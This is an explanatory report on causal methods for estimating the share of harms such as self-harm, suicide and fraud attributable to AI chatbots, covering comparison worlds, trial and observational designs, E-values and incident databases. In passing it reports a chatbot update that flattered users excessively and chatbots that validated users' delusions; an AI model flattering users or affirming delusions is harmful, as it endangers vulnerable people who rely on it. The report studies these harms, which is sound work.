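The direct effect compares users with non-users in the same city. The indirect effect compares non-users in this city with the same people in a city without the chatbot. The attributable fraction is based on the overall effect, which compares everyone in the two cities. The overall effect is 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7 points, so the attributable fraction is 0.7/2.7, again 26%.

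Interference can also make AI look better than it is. If AI screens some people's phone calls, scammers may call other people more often. The screened group then loses less than the unscreened group, even if total losses stay the same.

Feeds are a likely route for interference because they learn from many users at once. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers this problem in a field experiment that measured the share of celebrity videos in users' feeds. Signals from treated users could enter shared parts of the recommendation model and shift untreated users' feeds in the same direction. The paper gives reasons to expect little distortion, including that only 10% of users received the treatment. But if the platform made the change for everyone, all the signals feeding the shared model would come from treated users, so a test on 10% could understate the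 effect of a full rollout.

### When one exposure has many versions

In the bicycle trial, some participants might ride on hills and others on flat ground without the researchers knowing. Some people lose weight only on hills and others only on flat ground, so cycling has no single effect. The trial measures the average effect over the routes people happened to ride. A health service that then offered everyone flat rides could get a different result.

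"Daily chatbot use" bundles many more versions than that. Chatbots adapt to each user, so no two people receive quite the same exposure, and developers replace the underlying models while studies are still running. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) calls a variable of this kind a "composite exposure". If $q_k$ is the share of users with version $k$ and $r_k$ is their risk under that version, then

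$$\text{risk with daily use}=\sum_k q_k\,r_k$$

Suppose that daily use for homework leaves a 2% risk unchanged, while daily use for late-night company raises it to 4%. If a quarter of daily users want company, their average risk is 2.5% and the relative risk of daily use is 1.25. If three quarters do, the relative risk is 1.75, though the software is the same. If an update then reduced the risk with late-night use to 3%, the relative risk would fall to about 1.4, even if no user changed habits.

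A study that ignores differences between versions can still measure a real effect. Schwartz and colleagues stress this contrast with confounding, which can make a harmless exposure look harmful. However, *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) notes that such an estimate applies only where the mix of versions matches the sample's. For a chatbot, the estimate may apply only to the months in which the study ran.

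One remedy is to define the exposure more narrowly, for example as companionship conversations with one named model, but the product may be gone before anyone can use the answer. Another is to accept a range instead of a single estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) describes a method that allows for hidden versions and produces an interval. Either way, a study of a chatbot should state which models its participants used and when.

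### Choosing the comparison world

Suppose a million people use the same chatbot, and their yearly rate of some harm is 12 per 100,000. Their rate would have been different in other circumstances.

| What people use | Cases per 100,000 | Attributable fraction of the actual chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The actual chatbot | 12 | |
| No chatbot and no substitute | 13 | (12 − 13)/12 = −8% |
| Web search | 10.5 | (12 − 10.5)/12 = 12.5% |
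| A safer chatbot | 9 | (12 − 9)/12 = 25% |

The company could quote −8% and its critics 25%, and both would be right. The figures answer different questions.

The −8% compares the chatbot with nothing, so it is the relevant figure for a charity deciding whether to offer the chatbot where people have no other source of help. It also matches the strict definition of an attributable fraction, which, according to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, measures only how much harm would disappear if the exposure went away "while nothing else changed".

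The 12.5% is relevant to a ban or an age limit if the people who lose the chatbot would search the web instead. In practice, only some would. If a share $s$ searched the web and the rest used neither, the rate would be $10.5s + 13(1-s)$, which is below 12 only when $s$ is above 40%. Whether a ban reduces harm therefore depends on what people do instead, which no study of the chatbot's current users can establish by itself. This calculation assumes that the people who would search the web have the same risks as those who would not.

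The 25% figure is the relevant one for a regulator considering a safety standard or a developer deciding whether to release the safer version. It also depends on how people respond. If a quarter of users found the safer chatbot dull and moved to a rival app with a rate of 15, the overall rate would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 15 = 10.5, and half the benefit would be lost.

Users may also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. The better model succeeds as often as the other on routine requests and more often on difficult ones. Its excellent first drafts encourage people to bring it difficult requests, so its success rate in the second round is 72%, against 83% for the worse model. A safer chatbot could similarly have more bad outcomes per conversation if people in crisis trusted it more. To attribute harm in a population,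 an analyst needs to compare each model on the prompts it attracts, which Li distinguishes from comparing both on the same prompts. The analyst should also count what happens to people who would otherwise have sought help elsewhere.

In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, whether personal conversations with a chatbot appeared harmful depended on the comparison group. After four weeks, people who had discussed personal matters with a chatbot had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people in a separate trial who had spoken to a chatbot only once. The policy group had improved by 0.09 standard deviations relative to that baseline. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity and did no direct damage. This reading is tentative because they did not randomly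 assign people between the two trials.

Epidemiologists have argued about how precisely they must specify a comparison world. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* discusses Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman's argument that the number of deaths due to obesity is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction could bring people to the same weight with different effects on mortality. The paper objects that this view would prevent epidemiologists from studying conditions such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes at all. Defenders of the stricter view replied that an intervention must be well defined but need not be feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answered in *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al.* that nobody had made clear what "well defined" means.

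The objection is persuasive if the question is whether chatbots can cause a harm at all, because we can show that without planning any particular ban. But Hernán and Taubman have the better case when we want the percentage of harm attributable to chatbots. The invented chatbot has three attributable fractions, one of them negative, and choosing among them requires saying what replaces the chatbot.

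### Gross and net harm

The −8% is a net figure, equal to 120 cases among the million users instead of 130. The chatbot may have protected ten people and harmed nobody, or protected 70 and harmed 60. The rates are the same either way, as in Suzuki's hypothetical population.

The two possibilities call for different responses. If the chatbot harmed 60 people and protected 70, a version that protected the same 70 and harmed nobody would leave only 60 cases, half the actual number. If the chatbot harmed nobody, developers could reduce cases only by making it protect more people.

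Dividing users into groups can reveal some of the hidden harm. Suppose 100,000 of the million have a history of psychosis. This group has 45 cases with the chatbot and would have had 20 without it. The other 900,000 have 75 cases and would have had 110 without it. The chatbot then harmed at least 25 people and protected at least 35. The true numbers could be higher, because harms and benefits can also cancel out within each group.

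Kirk and colleagues found something similar. Over a month, the warm versions of their chatbot had no average effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). Yet for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to like the chatbot less while feeling sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it is not a clinical diagnosis. The result shows that the average effect on one measure can be close to zero while a minority of people get worse on another. It does not prove that the chatbot improved some people's health while damaging others'.

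Net harm is the right quantity for deciding whether a population would be better off without a product, but not for deciding compensation, because a family whose child was harmed doesn't benefit when the chatbot protects someone else's child. It can also hide an unfair distribution. In the psychosis example, the chatbot reduces the total number of cases but more than doubles them in the group already most at risk.

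### Whether "no AI at all" is still a meaningful comparison

Search engines use AI to rank results, banks use it to detect fraud, and cars use it to brake, so the web-search world in the table still includes AI. A world without any AI would have neither scammers' cloned voices nor banks' AI fraud detection, and nobody has measured how large fraud losses would be in that world.

"No AI" is also ambiguous about time, since it could mean that AI had never existed or that it disappeared tomorrow. The Global Burden of Disease project makes a similar distinction in *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*. *Attributable burden* is the present harm that different past exposure would have prevented, while *avoidable burden* is the future harm that changing exposure now could prevent. The two differ if an exposure has lasting effects, as smoking does.

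AI could leave such effects by eroding skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. The share of their unassisted examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused that fall, removing it now would not restore the old detection rate. Comparing assisted doctors with today's unassisted ones would also overstate AI's benefit, because AI would have caused part of the gap. However, the study only compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so another change may have caused the fall. In the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss after they removed the software. Experienced doctors had a detection rate of 28.3% before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. That result does not rule out a modest loss, or a larger one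 after years of use.

Epidemiologists cannot always use zero exposure as a baseline, because nobody can have zero cholesterol and no policy can remove all fine particles from outdoor air. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* therefore compares actual exposure with the distribution that would carry the lowest risk, which is zero for smoking but not for cholesterol. The lowest-risk level of AI exposure may not be zero either, since some uses protect people.

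*Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* defines four standard options for the comparison world. The *theoretical* minimum is the lowest possible risk, whether or not anyone could achieve it. The *plausible* minimum is imaginable but perhaps unlikely to be reached soon. For diarrhoea, the paper uses a world in which everyone boils and filters their water, washes their hands with soap and lives in a community with good sanitation. The *feasible* minimum is a level that some population has already reached, and the *cost-effective* minimum takes into account what the change would cost. For chatbots, the feasible minimum could be a world in which every product handled suicidal users as well as the best existing product does.

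Comparisons with specific, feasible changes are useful because someone can carry out the changes, and researchers can often test them by randomly assigning people to two versions of a product. A study of breastfeeding in Nigeria, *Population attributable risk of key modifiable risk factors associated with non-exclusive breastfeeding*, uses the potential impact fraction to estimate the effect of such a change. The change can also be an increase in AI use. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* defines a preventable fraction as the share of cases that would not occur if everybody received a protective treatment. Researchers could use it to estimate the share of crashes that automatic braking in every car would prevent.

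But a feasible baseline can hide a flaw shared by all products. If every chatbot on the market had a rate of 12 cases per 100,000, the attributable fraction measured against the best chatbot would be zero, even though web search would have led to 12.5% fewer cases. Regulators who use the best existing product as their standard therefore also need a comparison from outside the industry.

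## Estimating what would have happened without AI

After choosing a comparison world, an analyst has to estimate how much harm it would contain. Every study design uses something observable as a stand-in for that amount, which requires an assumption that the analyst can't fully check with the data.

| Design | Stand-in for the world without AI | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People assigned by chance to a control group | The control group really goes without the AI |
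| Cohort study | People who chose not to use it | Researchers have measured every important difference between users and non-users |
| Case-control study | The AI use of people who did not come to harm | These people represent the population that produced the cases |
| Target trial emulation | Non-users who met the same entry conditions on the same start date | As for a cohort study |
| Interrupted time series | A projection from earlier years | The earlier pattern would have continued |
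| Difference-in-differences | The change over time in a less exposed group | Both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Benchmark comparison | Published rates for a wider population | The benchmark covers similar people and conditions and counts harm in the same way |

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups differ only by luck in depression, loneliness and everything else before researchers compare their outcomes. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a medical chatbot trial that randomised both physicians and patients. Of 179 physicians, 117 were assigned to an exposed group, and chance then decided which of their patients could use the chatbot. The other 62 physicians saw only patients without it. Randomising physicians matters because a doctor who meets chatbot users all day may start treating every patient differently.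 Researchers can measure that effect by comparing the exposed physicians' patients who had no chatbot with the other physicians' patients.

Most trials are too small and too short to detect the harms that worry people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. But a trial of that size, if it measures each person once, can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations. It would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.06, the size that Kirk and colleagues found for emotional health.

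Trials of rare harms need far more participants. The US suicide rate in 2024 was 13.7 per 100,000, according to *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate within a year, a trial would need about 170,000 people in each group, and no ethics board would let researchers assign people to a product they suspected of doubling their risk of suicide. A developer could randomly assign that many users to its current chatbot or a safer version, but the result would not show what happens without any chatbot.

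Control groups are also hard to keep free of AI. If 40% of the control group uses a chatbot anyway and is affected in the same way as the treatment group, the measured difference will be 40% too small.

### Cohort and case-control studies

A cohort study can last for years and cover AI use that people choose for themselves. Researchers record who uses AI, along with traits such as income and mental health, then follow everyone and count the harms.

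Adjusting for a confounder often fails because researchers have measured the confounder badly. In the earlier example of 5,000 teenagers, a harmless chatbot appeared to double the risk of self-harm because more of its daily users were depressed. Suppose a questionnaire detects only half of the depressed teenagers in each group. Among teenagers with no recorded depression, 18 of 800 daily users and 48 of 3,800 others harm themselves. The relative risk among them is still 1.78, even after researchers adjust for depression.

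Cohort studies are inefficient for rare harms, since nearly everyone in them stays well. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who were harmed, select controls from the same population and ask both groups about their earlier AI use. Suppose 120 of 300 teenagers in hospital for self-harm had used a chatbot daily, compared with 150 of 600 controls. The odds ratio is (120/180)/(150/450), or 2. Because 40% of the cases were daily users, Miettinen's formula gives an attributable fraction of 20%.

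The main weakness of this method is its reliance on memory, because families search for reasons after a crisis and may recall chatbot use that controls would forget to mention. If 50 of the 150 daily users among the controls failed to mention their chatbot, the odds ratio would rise to 3.3 and the attributable fraction to 28%. Usage logs would avoid this problem.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collects 185 reports that could serve as the cases in a case-control study. Many of the people were isolated, and in almost half of the cases the chatbot had validated a delusion. Without controls, we can't tell whether isolation was more common among these people than among other heavy users.

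### Emulating a trial of chatbots and depression

In a target trial emulation, researchers write the protocol of the trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it with observational data. Parikh and colleagues list the method among those suited to AI, and their proposed study of chatbot use and new depression specifies most of such a protocol.

| Part of the protocol | Proposal |
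|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 13 to 17, with no previous diagnosis of depression |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-reports and app-usage logs |
| Outcome | A new depressive episode, meaning a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire for adolescents |
| Confounders | Mental health at the start, socioeconomic status, social media use and relationships with peers |
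| Analysis | Methods for an exposure that varies in amount and over time |

A full protocol would also specify which patterns of use to compare, such as an hour a day against none, and the date from which to follow each teenager. Researchers can easily bias the result by using behavior after that date to assign teenagers to groups. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers begin using a harmless chatbot daily and 1,000 do not, and that 100 in each group become depressed during the year. Forty of the depressed users then lose interest and stop. If the researchers count only teenagers who kept going for all 12 months as users, they find 60 cases among 960 users (6.3%) and 140 among 1,040 others (13.5%), so the chatbot seems to halve the risk. A trial would avoid this error by assigning people to groups on the first day and keeping them there, and an emulation should do the same.

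Mood causes a further difficulty because it changes during the study. A teenager's low mood in March may lead to more chatbot use in April, which makes mood a confounder. But chatbot use in February may have caused the low mood, which makes mood a mediator as well. Ordinary adjustment handles only one of these roles. The marginal structural model, one of the methods Parikh and colleagues recommend, weights the teenagers instead. If 80% of teenagers with low mood use the chatbot that month and 20% do not, each user counts 1.25 times and each non-user five times. In the weighted data, mood no longer predicts use, and the effect of earlier use on mood remains.

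Parikh and colleagues name four threats to their study. The meaning of "daily use" may shift as platforms change, and the chatbot itself will change between measurements. Teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and adjusting for their mental health at the start can only partly correct for this. Chatbots may also displace other activities. If a teenager gives up football to chat, the lost exercise is part of the chatbot's effect when the comparison is with no chatbot, but not when it is with a safer chatbot that takes up as much time.

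### Projecting expected deaths: the 988 crisis line

When a change reaches a whole country at once, there is no unexposed group to compare against. Researchers can instead use an interrupted time series, in which they fit a model to data from before the change, project it forward and compare the projection with what happened.

Vishal Patel and colleagues used this design to study the American suicide hotline, which changed from a ten-digit number to 988 in July 2022, with more than $1.5 billion in extra funding. According to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026), they fitted a seasonal model to death records from January 1999 onwards. This kind of model predicts each figure from recent figures, the trend and the time of year. For people aged 15 to 34, it projected 39,901 suicides between July 2022 and December 2024 (95% confidence interval 38,924 to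 40,878). The actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 or 11.0% fewer.

The baseline included the pandemic, when suicides might have been unusually high, so the researchers repeated the projection without 2020 to 2022. Deaths were still lower than expected. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Patel takes this as a sign that the drop was more than a return to pre-pandemic levels.

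The size of the shortfall still depends on the projected trend. *Simpler is better when it comes to saving lives* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that the rate in this age group rose from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to nearly 18 in 2022, or about 4% a year. The rise may have been ending anyway. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) found that the rate for the whole population rose from 2003 to 2018 and did not change significantly over the next five years. But a levelling-off can't fully explain the shortfall, because the rate among young people fell to about 15.

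Other changes in the same years may have contributed, including greater awareness of mental health, wider services and shifts in the economy. The researchers compared states to look for a link with hotline use. Suicides were 18.2% below expectation in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), and 10.6% below in the ten where calls rose least (by 24%). But Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, an outside researcher interviewed by Scientific American, points out that states with higher uptake may also have invested more in other kinds of prevention.

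The state figures also suggest that extra calls account for only part of the shortfall. A straight line through the two points gives a shortfall of about 9% where calls did not rise. Two points are weak evidence for this estimate, but something common to all states, such as a nationwide change or a projection that was too high, probably caused much of the shortfall.

AI is a possible rival explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after the 988 hotline began. In Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than the hotline as a possible source of support. Nobody has shown that chatbots reduced suicides in this period, but the projection can't separate their effect from the hotline's. A study that projected suicides from 2022 to measure the effect of chatbots couldn't separate the two either.

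Interrupted time series also fail when the way cases are counted changes. Death certificates are fairly consistent, but hospital records are not. *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us* (Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues, 2025) examined American 10- to 19-year-olds from 2006 to 2021. Emergency visits with a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts rose by 459%, while suicides rose by 66%. Much of the gap probably came from more screening and new coding rules, which, for example, let doctors record suicidal thoughts as a second diagnosis alongside a mental disorder. If hospitals began asking every young patient about chatbots and suicidal thoughts, recorded cases would probably rise again.

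### Launches, bans, outages and model updates

A comparison group helps to separate the effect of one change from everything else that happened at the time. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the comparison group's change from the exposed group's:

$$\text{effect}=(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{exposed}}-(\text{after}-\text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Suppose one country bans companion chatbots for minors, and its rate of teenage self-harm falls from 400 to 380 per 100,000. In a neighbouring country without a ban, the rate falls from 410 to 400. The estimated effect of the ban is −20 − (−10), or 10 fewer cases per 100,000. The two countries can start at different levels, but the estimate is wrong if their rates would have changed by different amounts without the ban. Researchers usually check whether the rates changed by similar amounts before the ban. If they did, the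 estimate is more credible, but this doesn't prove that the pattern would have continued.

The launch of an AI product affects some groups more than others, so researchers can compare how their outcomes change. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which AI could easily do the students' work with courses in which it could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. It notes that the technology, students' use of it and instructors' policies all kept changing after the release. An estimate from this design therefore combines the effect of the launch with the effects of those later changes.

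Researchers can also compare people before and after they adopt an AI product, as they would before and after a launch. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", meaning a companion made with the app Replika. It compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were similar people who used general chatbots, voice assistants or neither. Language about grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased among the Replika users relative to the others. But some people may have downloaded the app because of a bereavement or a break-up, which would have increased their distress anyway. Matching people on their earlier posts can't correct for such a recent event.

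Bans sometimes apply to one age group. In October 2025, Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, said that minors would lose access to its free-form conversations. A researcher could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the ban. If the younger group moved to other apps or lied about their age, the study would measure the effect of the ban, which is useful to regulators, but not the effect of going without chatbots.

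Outages of AI services happen at times unrelated to users' moods, which makes them good experiments on immediate effects. However, their brevity makes effects on suicide hard to detect. The United States has about 133 suicides a day, and chance variation gives that count a standard deviation of nearly 12. A one-day nationwide outage would have to change the count by about 17% to be distinguishable from chance.

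Model updates often reach all users at once, which leaves no comparison group. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* collects 185 reports, in which most harms began between April and September 2025. The paper mentions the update but notes that growing use could explain the cluster. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations that April, so even a sharp rise in harms would have had at least two possible causes. Releasing each update to randomly chosen users first would solve this by providing a comparison group.

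Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, combined 19 changes to AI companions and chatbots, including shutdowns, restrictions and model changes. They collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. A simplified form of their model is

$$\text{expected level on day } t=\text{baseline}+\beta t+\text{controls}+\theta+\psi t$$

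where $\beta$ is the earlier trend, and $\theta$ and $\psi$ apply only after the change. The controls come from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant, which capture news and moods affecting Reddit in general. The immediate jump, $\theta$, corresponded to a 10% rise in the odds that a post expressed anxiety and an 11% rise for suicidal expression. The 95% interval for suicidal expression runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Changes that removed something users relied on to sustain the relationship had larger effects on suicidal expression than changes that did not.

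These results are based on what people write, and distressed users may simply post more often after a change. The choice of events could also exaggerate the effect, because Do and colleagues included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, unless users had lost access to the companion altogether. Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only the harm of taking a companion away. It would not show whether someone who grieves for a lost companion would have been better or worse off never having had it.

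### Benchmark rates

An analyst without a comparison group can borrow one from published statistics. The steps are to divide the AI's users into groups by age, sex or other traits, multiply the size of each group by its published rate of harm, and add up the results:

$$\text{expected cases}=\sum_k n_k r_k$$

Comparisons of automated cars with human drivers work in this way, with miles driven under various conditions in place of people.

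The typical mistake is to count the harm that occurred differently from the harm expected without AI. Suppose a chatbot company with a million users learns of 60 suicides among them in a year. At the national rate, one would expect 137, so the chatbot seems to prevent more than half. But the national figure comes from death certificates, while the company learns of a death only if a relative, a journalist or a lawyer contacts it. Its users may also be younger, healthier or lonelier than the general population.

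### Climate attribution and machine-learned comparison worlds

Climate scientists have no second planet to use as a control group, so they simulate one. They measure the influence of climate change on an extreme event with the *fraction of attributable risk*:

$$FAR=1-\frac{P_0}{P_1}$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability of the event in the present climate and $P_0$ is its probability in a climate without human-induced warming. If a fire has a 2% chance of growing explosively today and would have had a 1.65% chance in the cooler climate, the fraction is 17.5%. If the relative risk $RR$ is $P_1/P_0$, this fraction equals the excess fraction, $(RR-1)/RR$.

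Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested whether machine learning can estimate these probabilities. They used 17,910 fire days in California between 2003 and 2020 and defined extreme growth as more than 10,000 acres in a day. They trained several models on the actual conditions, then gave the models conditions from climate simulations of a pre-industrial world.

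The models predicted extreme growth about equally well, yet on 67% of the extreme days their estimates differed on whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. On a typical day, the highest estimate of the relative risk was 4.7 times the lowest. The estimates for all days together varied much less between models. All of them indicated that climate change had raised the risk, and the combined fraction was 17.5% (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 27.0%).

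In simulations where Chou and colleagues knew the true answer, a model's accuracy under actual conditions was a poor guide to its accuracy about counterfactual ones. A standard score for how well a model ranks risky days above safe ones had a correlation of only 0.19 with the error in attribution. Calibration, the match between average predicted and actual risk, was a much better guide in the pre-industrial comparison, but a weak one for a far hotter future, because the models had little data from such conditions. Even with the best correction they tried, the intervals contained the true pre-industrial effect only 68% of the time.

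A machine-learning estimate of a world without chatbots would probably be less reliable than one for a cooler California. Physics can be used to estimate the weather in a cooler climate, but no comparable theory predicts what teenagers' friendships, sleep and web searches would be like without AI. A model trained on data from 2026 would also have few examples of people whom AI had not affected. If estimates in a lawsuit were as unstable as the single-day estimates, each side could choose an accurate-looking model that favoured it. Because of this instability, Chou and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models and attributing groups of events instead of individual ones.

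### The smallest effect that national counts can reveal

Yearly counts vary by chance even when nothing changes. If deaths occur independently, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 48,824 suicides for 2024 and a provisional 48,789 for 2025, so the standard deviation is about 221 in either year. An effect of 1%, or about 488 deaths, is 2.2 standard deviations, just above the usual threshold of two for statistical significance.

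That is the best case, in which the analyst knows exactly how many deaths to expect. If the analyst uses the previous year's count as the expected number, chance affects both years, and the standard deviation of the difference is 312, so a 1% effect is only 1.6 standard deviations. Late records add to the noise. In the May 2026 data, suicides in 2025 were 35 below the 2024 figure, but by September KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 count nearly 250 above the 2024 count.

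Ordinary trends are larger still. The CDC report *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* shows that the share of US emergency visits involving a suspected suicide attempt fell by 7.0% between 2021 and 2025, and by 20.8% among 12- to 17-year-olds. A good model can predict some of this change, but even in the 988 study, the interval around the expected number was about 2.4% either way, two and a half times as wide as chance alone would make it.

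Flat national suicide figures can't show that chatbots are harmless, because an effect too small to see in them can still be serious. If a chatbot doubled the suicide risk of 1% of the population, and those people otherwise had average risk, it would raise the national total by 1%. That would mean nearly 500 more deaths a year, yet the annual count might not look unusual.

Studying a smaller group helps only if exposure is concentrated in it, because random variation is proportionally larger in smaller counts. For a count of $N$ deaths, two standard deviations equal $2/\sqrt{N}$ of the count, which is 0.9% for the whole country, 1.7% for people aged 15 to 34 (about 14,200 suicides a year), and 20% for a group with 100 deaths.

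### Negative controls, E-values and bounds

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero, so any apparent effect reveals bias. Patel and colleagues used cancer deaths, which a crisis line should not affect, and found no significant change. They also found no comparable fall in suicides among young people in England, which had no similar hotline reform. The English comparison is more informative, because the cancer result does little to exclude explanations such as a stronger economy or less stigma, which could reduce suicides without affecting cancer deaths.

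People aged 65 and over, who use the hotline less, had 4.5% fewer suicides than expected. If whatever caused that shortfall also reduced suicides among the young by 4.5%, the hotline could account for only 6.5 points of their 11% drop, or about 2,600 fewer deaths. A study of chatbots could similarly test whether chatbot use in 2026 "predicts" depression in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If it did, the users must already have differed from other people.

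An *E-value* shows how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced it in 2017. For a relative risk above 1,

$$E=RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For a relative risk of 2, the E-value is 3.4. A confounder could produce the whole association if it were 3.4 times as common among the exposed and multiplied the risk of harm by 3.4. If one of these links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. In the original teenage example, depression was more than strong enough, because it was four times as common among daily users and multiplied the risk by six. An E-value of 3.4 is not reassuring for chatbots and self-harm, though it might be for an exposure unrelated to mental health. The E-value also does not account for reverse causation, faulty memory or selective reporting.

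*Bounds* replace a single estimate with the range that the data and stated assumptions allow. In the example of a city of 10,000, the 2,000 daily chatbot users had 60 cases of self-harm and the other 8,000 residents had 160. If one person's use does not affect anyone else, the 160 cases would have occurred without the chatbot, which can therefore account for at most the other 60, or 27% of the total. This upper bound requires no assumption about confounding. There is no useful lower bound, because without further assumptions the chatbot might have protected nearly all its users from self-harm.

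The range narrows considerably under the modest assumption that, without the chatbot, the daily users' risk would have been between one and two times the other residents' 2%. They would then have had between 40 and 80 cases, so the attributable fraction lies between 9.1% and −9.1%. Determining whether the chatbot did harm or good would take better information about how the users differed from other people before they started using it, rather than a larger sample.

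## The data needed and the data that exist

An analyst needs seven kinds of data to estimate how much of a harm is attributable to AI. All seven exist in some form, but each source has a serious defect.

| What an estimate requires | Best existing source | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outcome counts | Death certificates | Good for suicides and fatal crashes, but they leave out non-fatal self-harm and fraud |
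| Exposure among cases | Incident databases and lawsuits | Include a case only if somebody noticed the AI and reported it |
| Exposure in the population | General surveys, such as the one that Parikh and colleagues analyse | Small samples, and people misjudge their own use |
| Confounders | Health surveys and medical records | Seldom record AI use |
| Timing of use and harm | Company usage logs | Companies control access, and the logs rarely show what happened to the user |
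| Model version | Company logs and release notes | Users can switch models, and scam reports often name no developer |
| Comparison group | Non-users in general surveys | Nobody follows their health, and AI may affect them indirectly |

The sources are also hard to link. A death certificate shows that someone died by suicide and a chatbot company's log shows what someone typed, but researchers usually cannot find out whether the two records belong to the same person.

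### Incident databases

The best-known records of AI harm are two collections of news reports, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both group articles about the same event under one title. When Mengesha and colleagues examined them in 2026, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm.

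The AIID relies on volunteers, most of whom submit articles they happen to come across. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people. Human editors then merge the reports and decide what counts as an incident. The OECD monitor is largely automated. It takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. It processes news in four-day windows, so a lawsuit reported months after a death may appear as a second incident. This inflates its counts. For chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found only three separate cases among 77 matching entries after removing duplicates and general stories about the problem.

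Far more incidents never reach either database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to a person who reports it. The report then has to be found and accepted as relevant before it enters a database. If half of the harms reaching each of these six stages passed it, the database would contain about 16 of every 1,000.

Some harms come to public attention much more easily than others. An American chatbot's shocking reply can spread online within hours and draw a public statement from the company. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

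Reporting also changes over time. Reported incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of the increase. The reports also often lack basic facts. The developer of the AI is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023, frequently because a news story about a scam names the platform that carried it but not the AI tool used to make it.

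Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' counts as a lower bound on harm. Once an analyst has removed duplicates and claims that proved false, this is reasonable for AI-involved harm, but not for AI-attributable harm, which can be smaller than the count or even negative.

### The method of Mengesha and colleagues

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that uses incident databases but does not depend on them. It starts with a precise *monitoring question* that specifies the subject [S], the opportunity for harm [O], the risk event [R] and the timeframe [T]. The template is "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For example, an analyst might ask how many US adults who receive a cloned-voice call lose money each calendar year. If a search of the databases finds many incidents that match only part of the question, the question may be too narrow.

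The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers, depending on the evidence.

| Tier | Method | When the analyst uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, as with official crash filings |
| 2 | Combined proxies | Several partial sources together give an estimate |
| 3 | Expert judgment | No data support even a rough estimate, but experts can give a plausible range |
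| 4 | Abstention | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they cannot agree |

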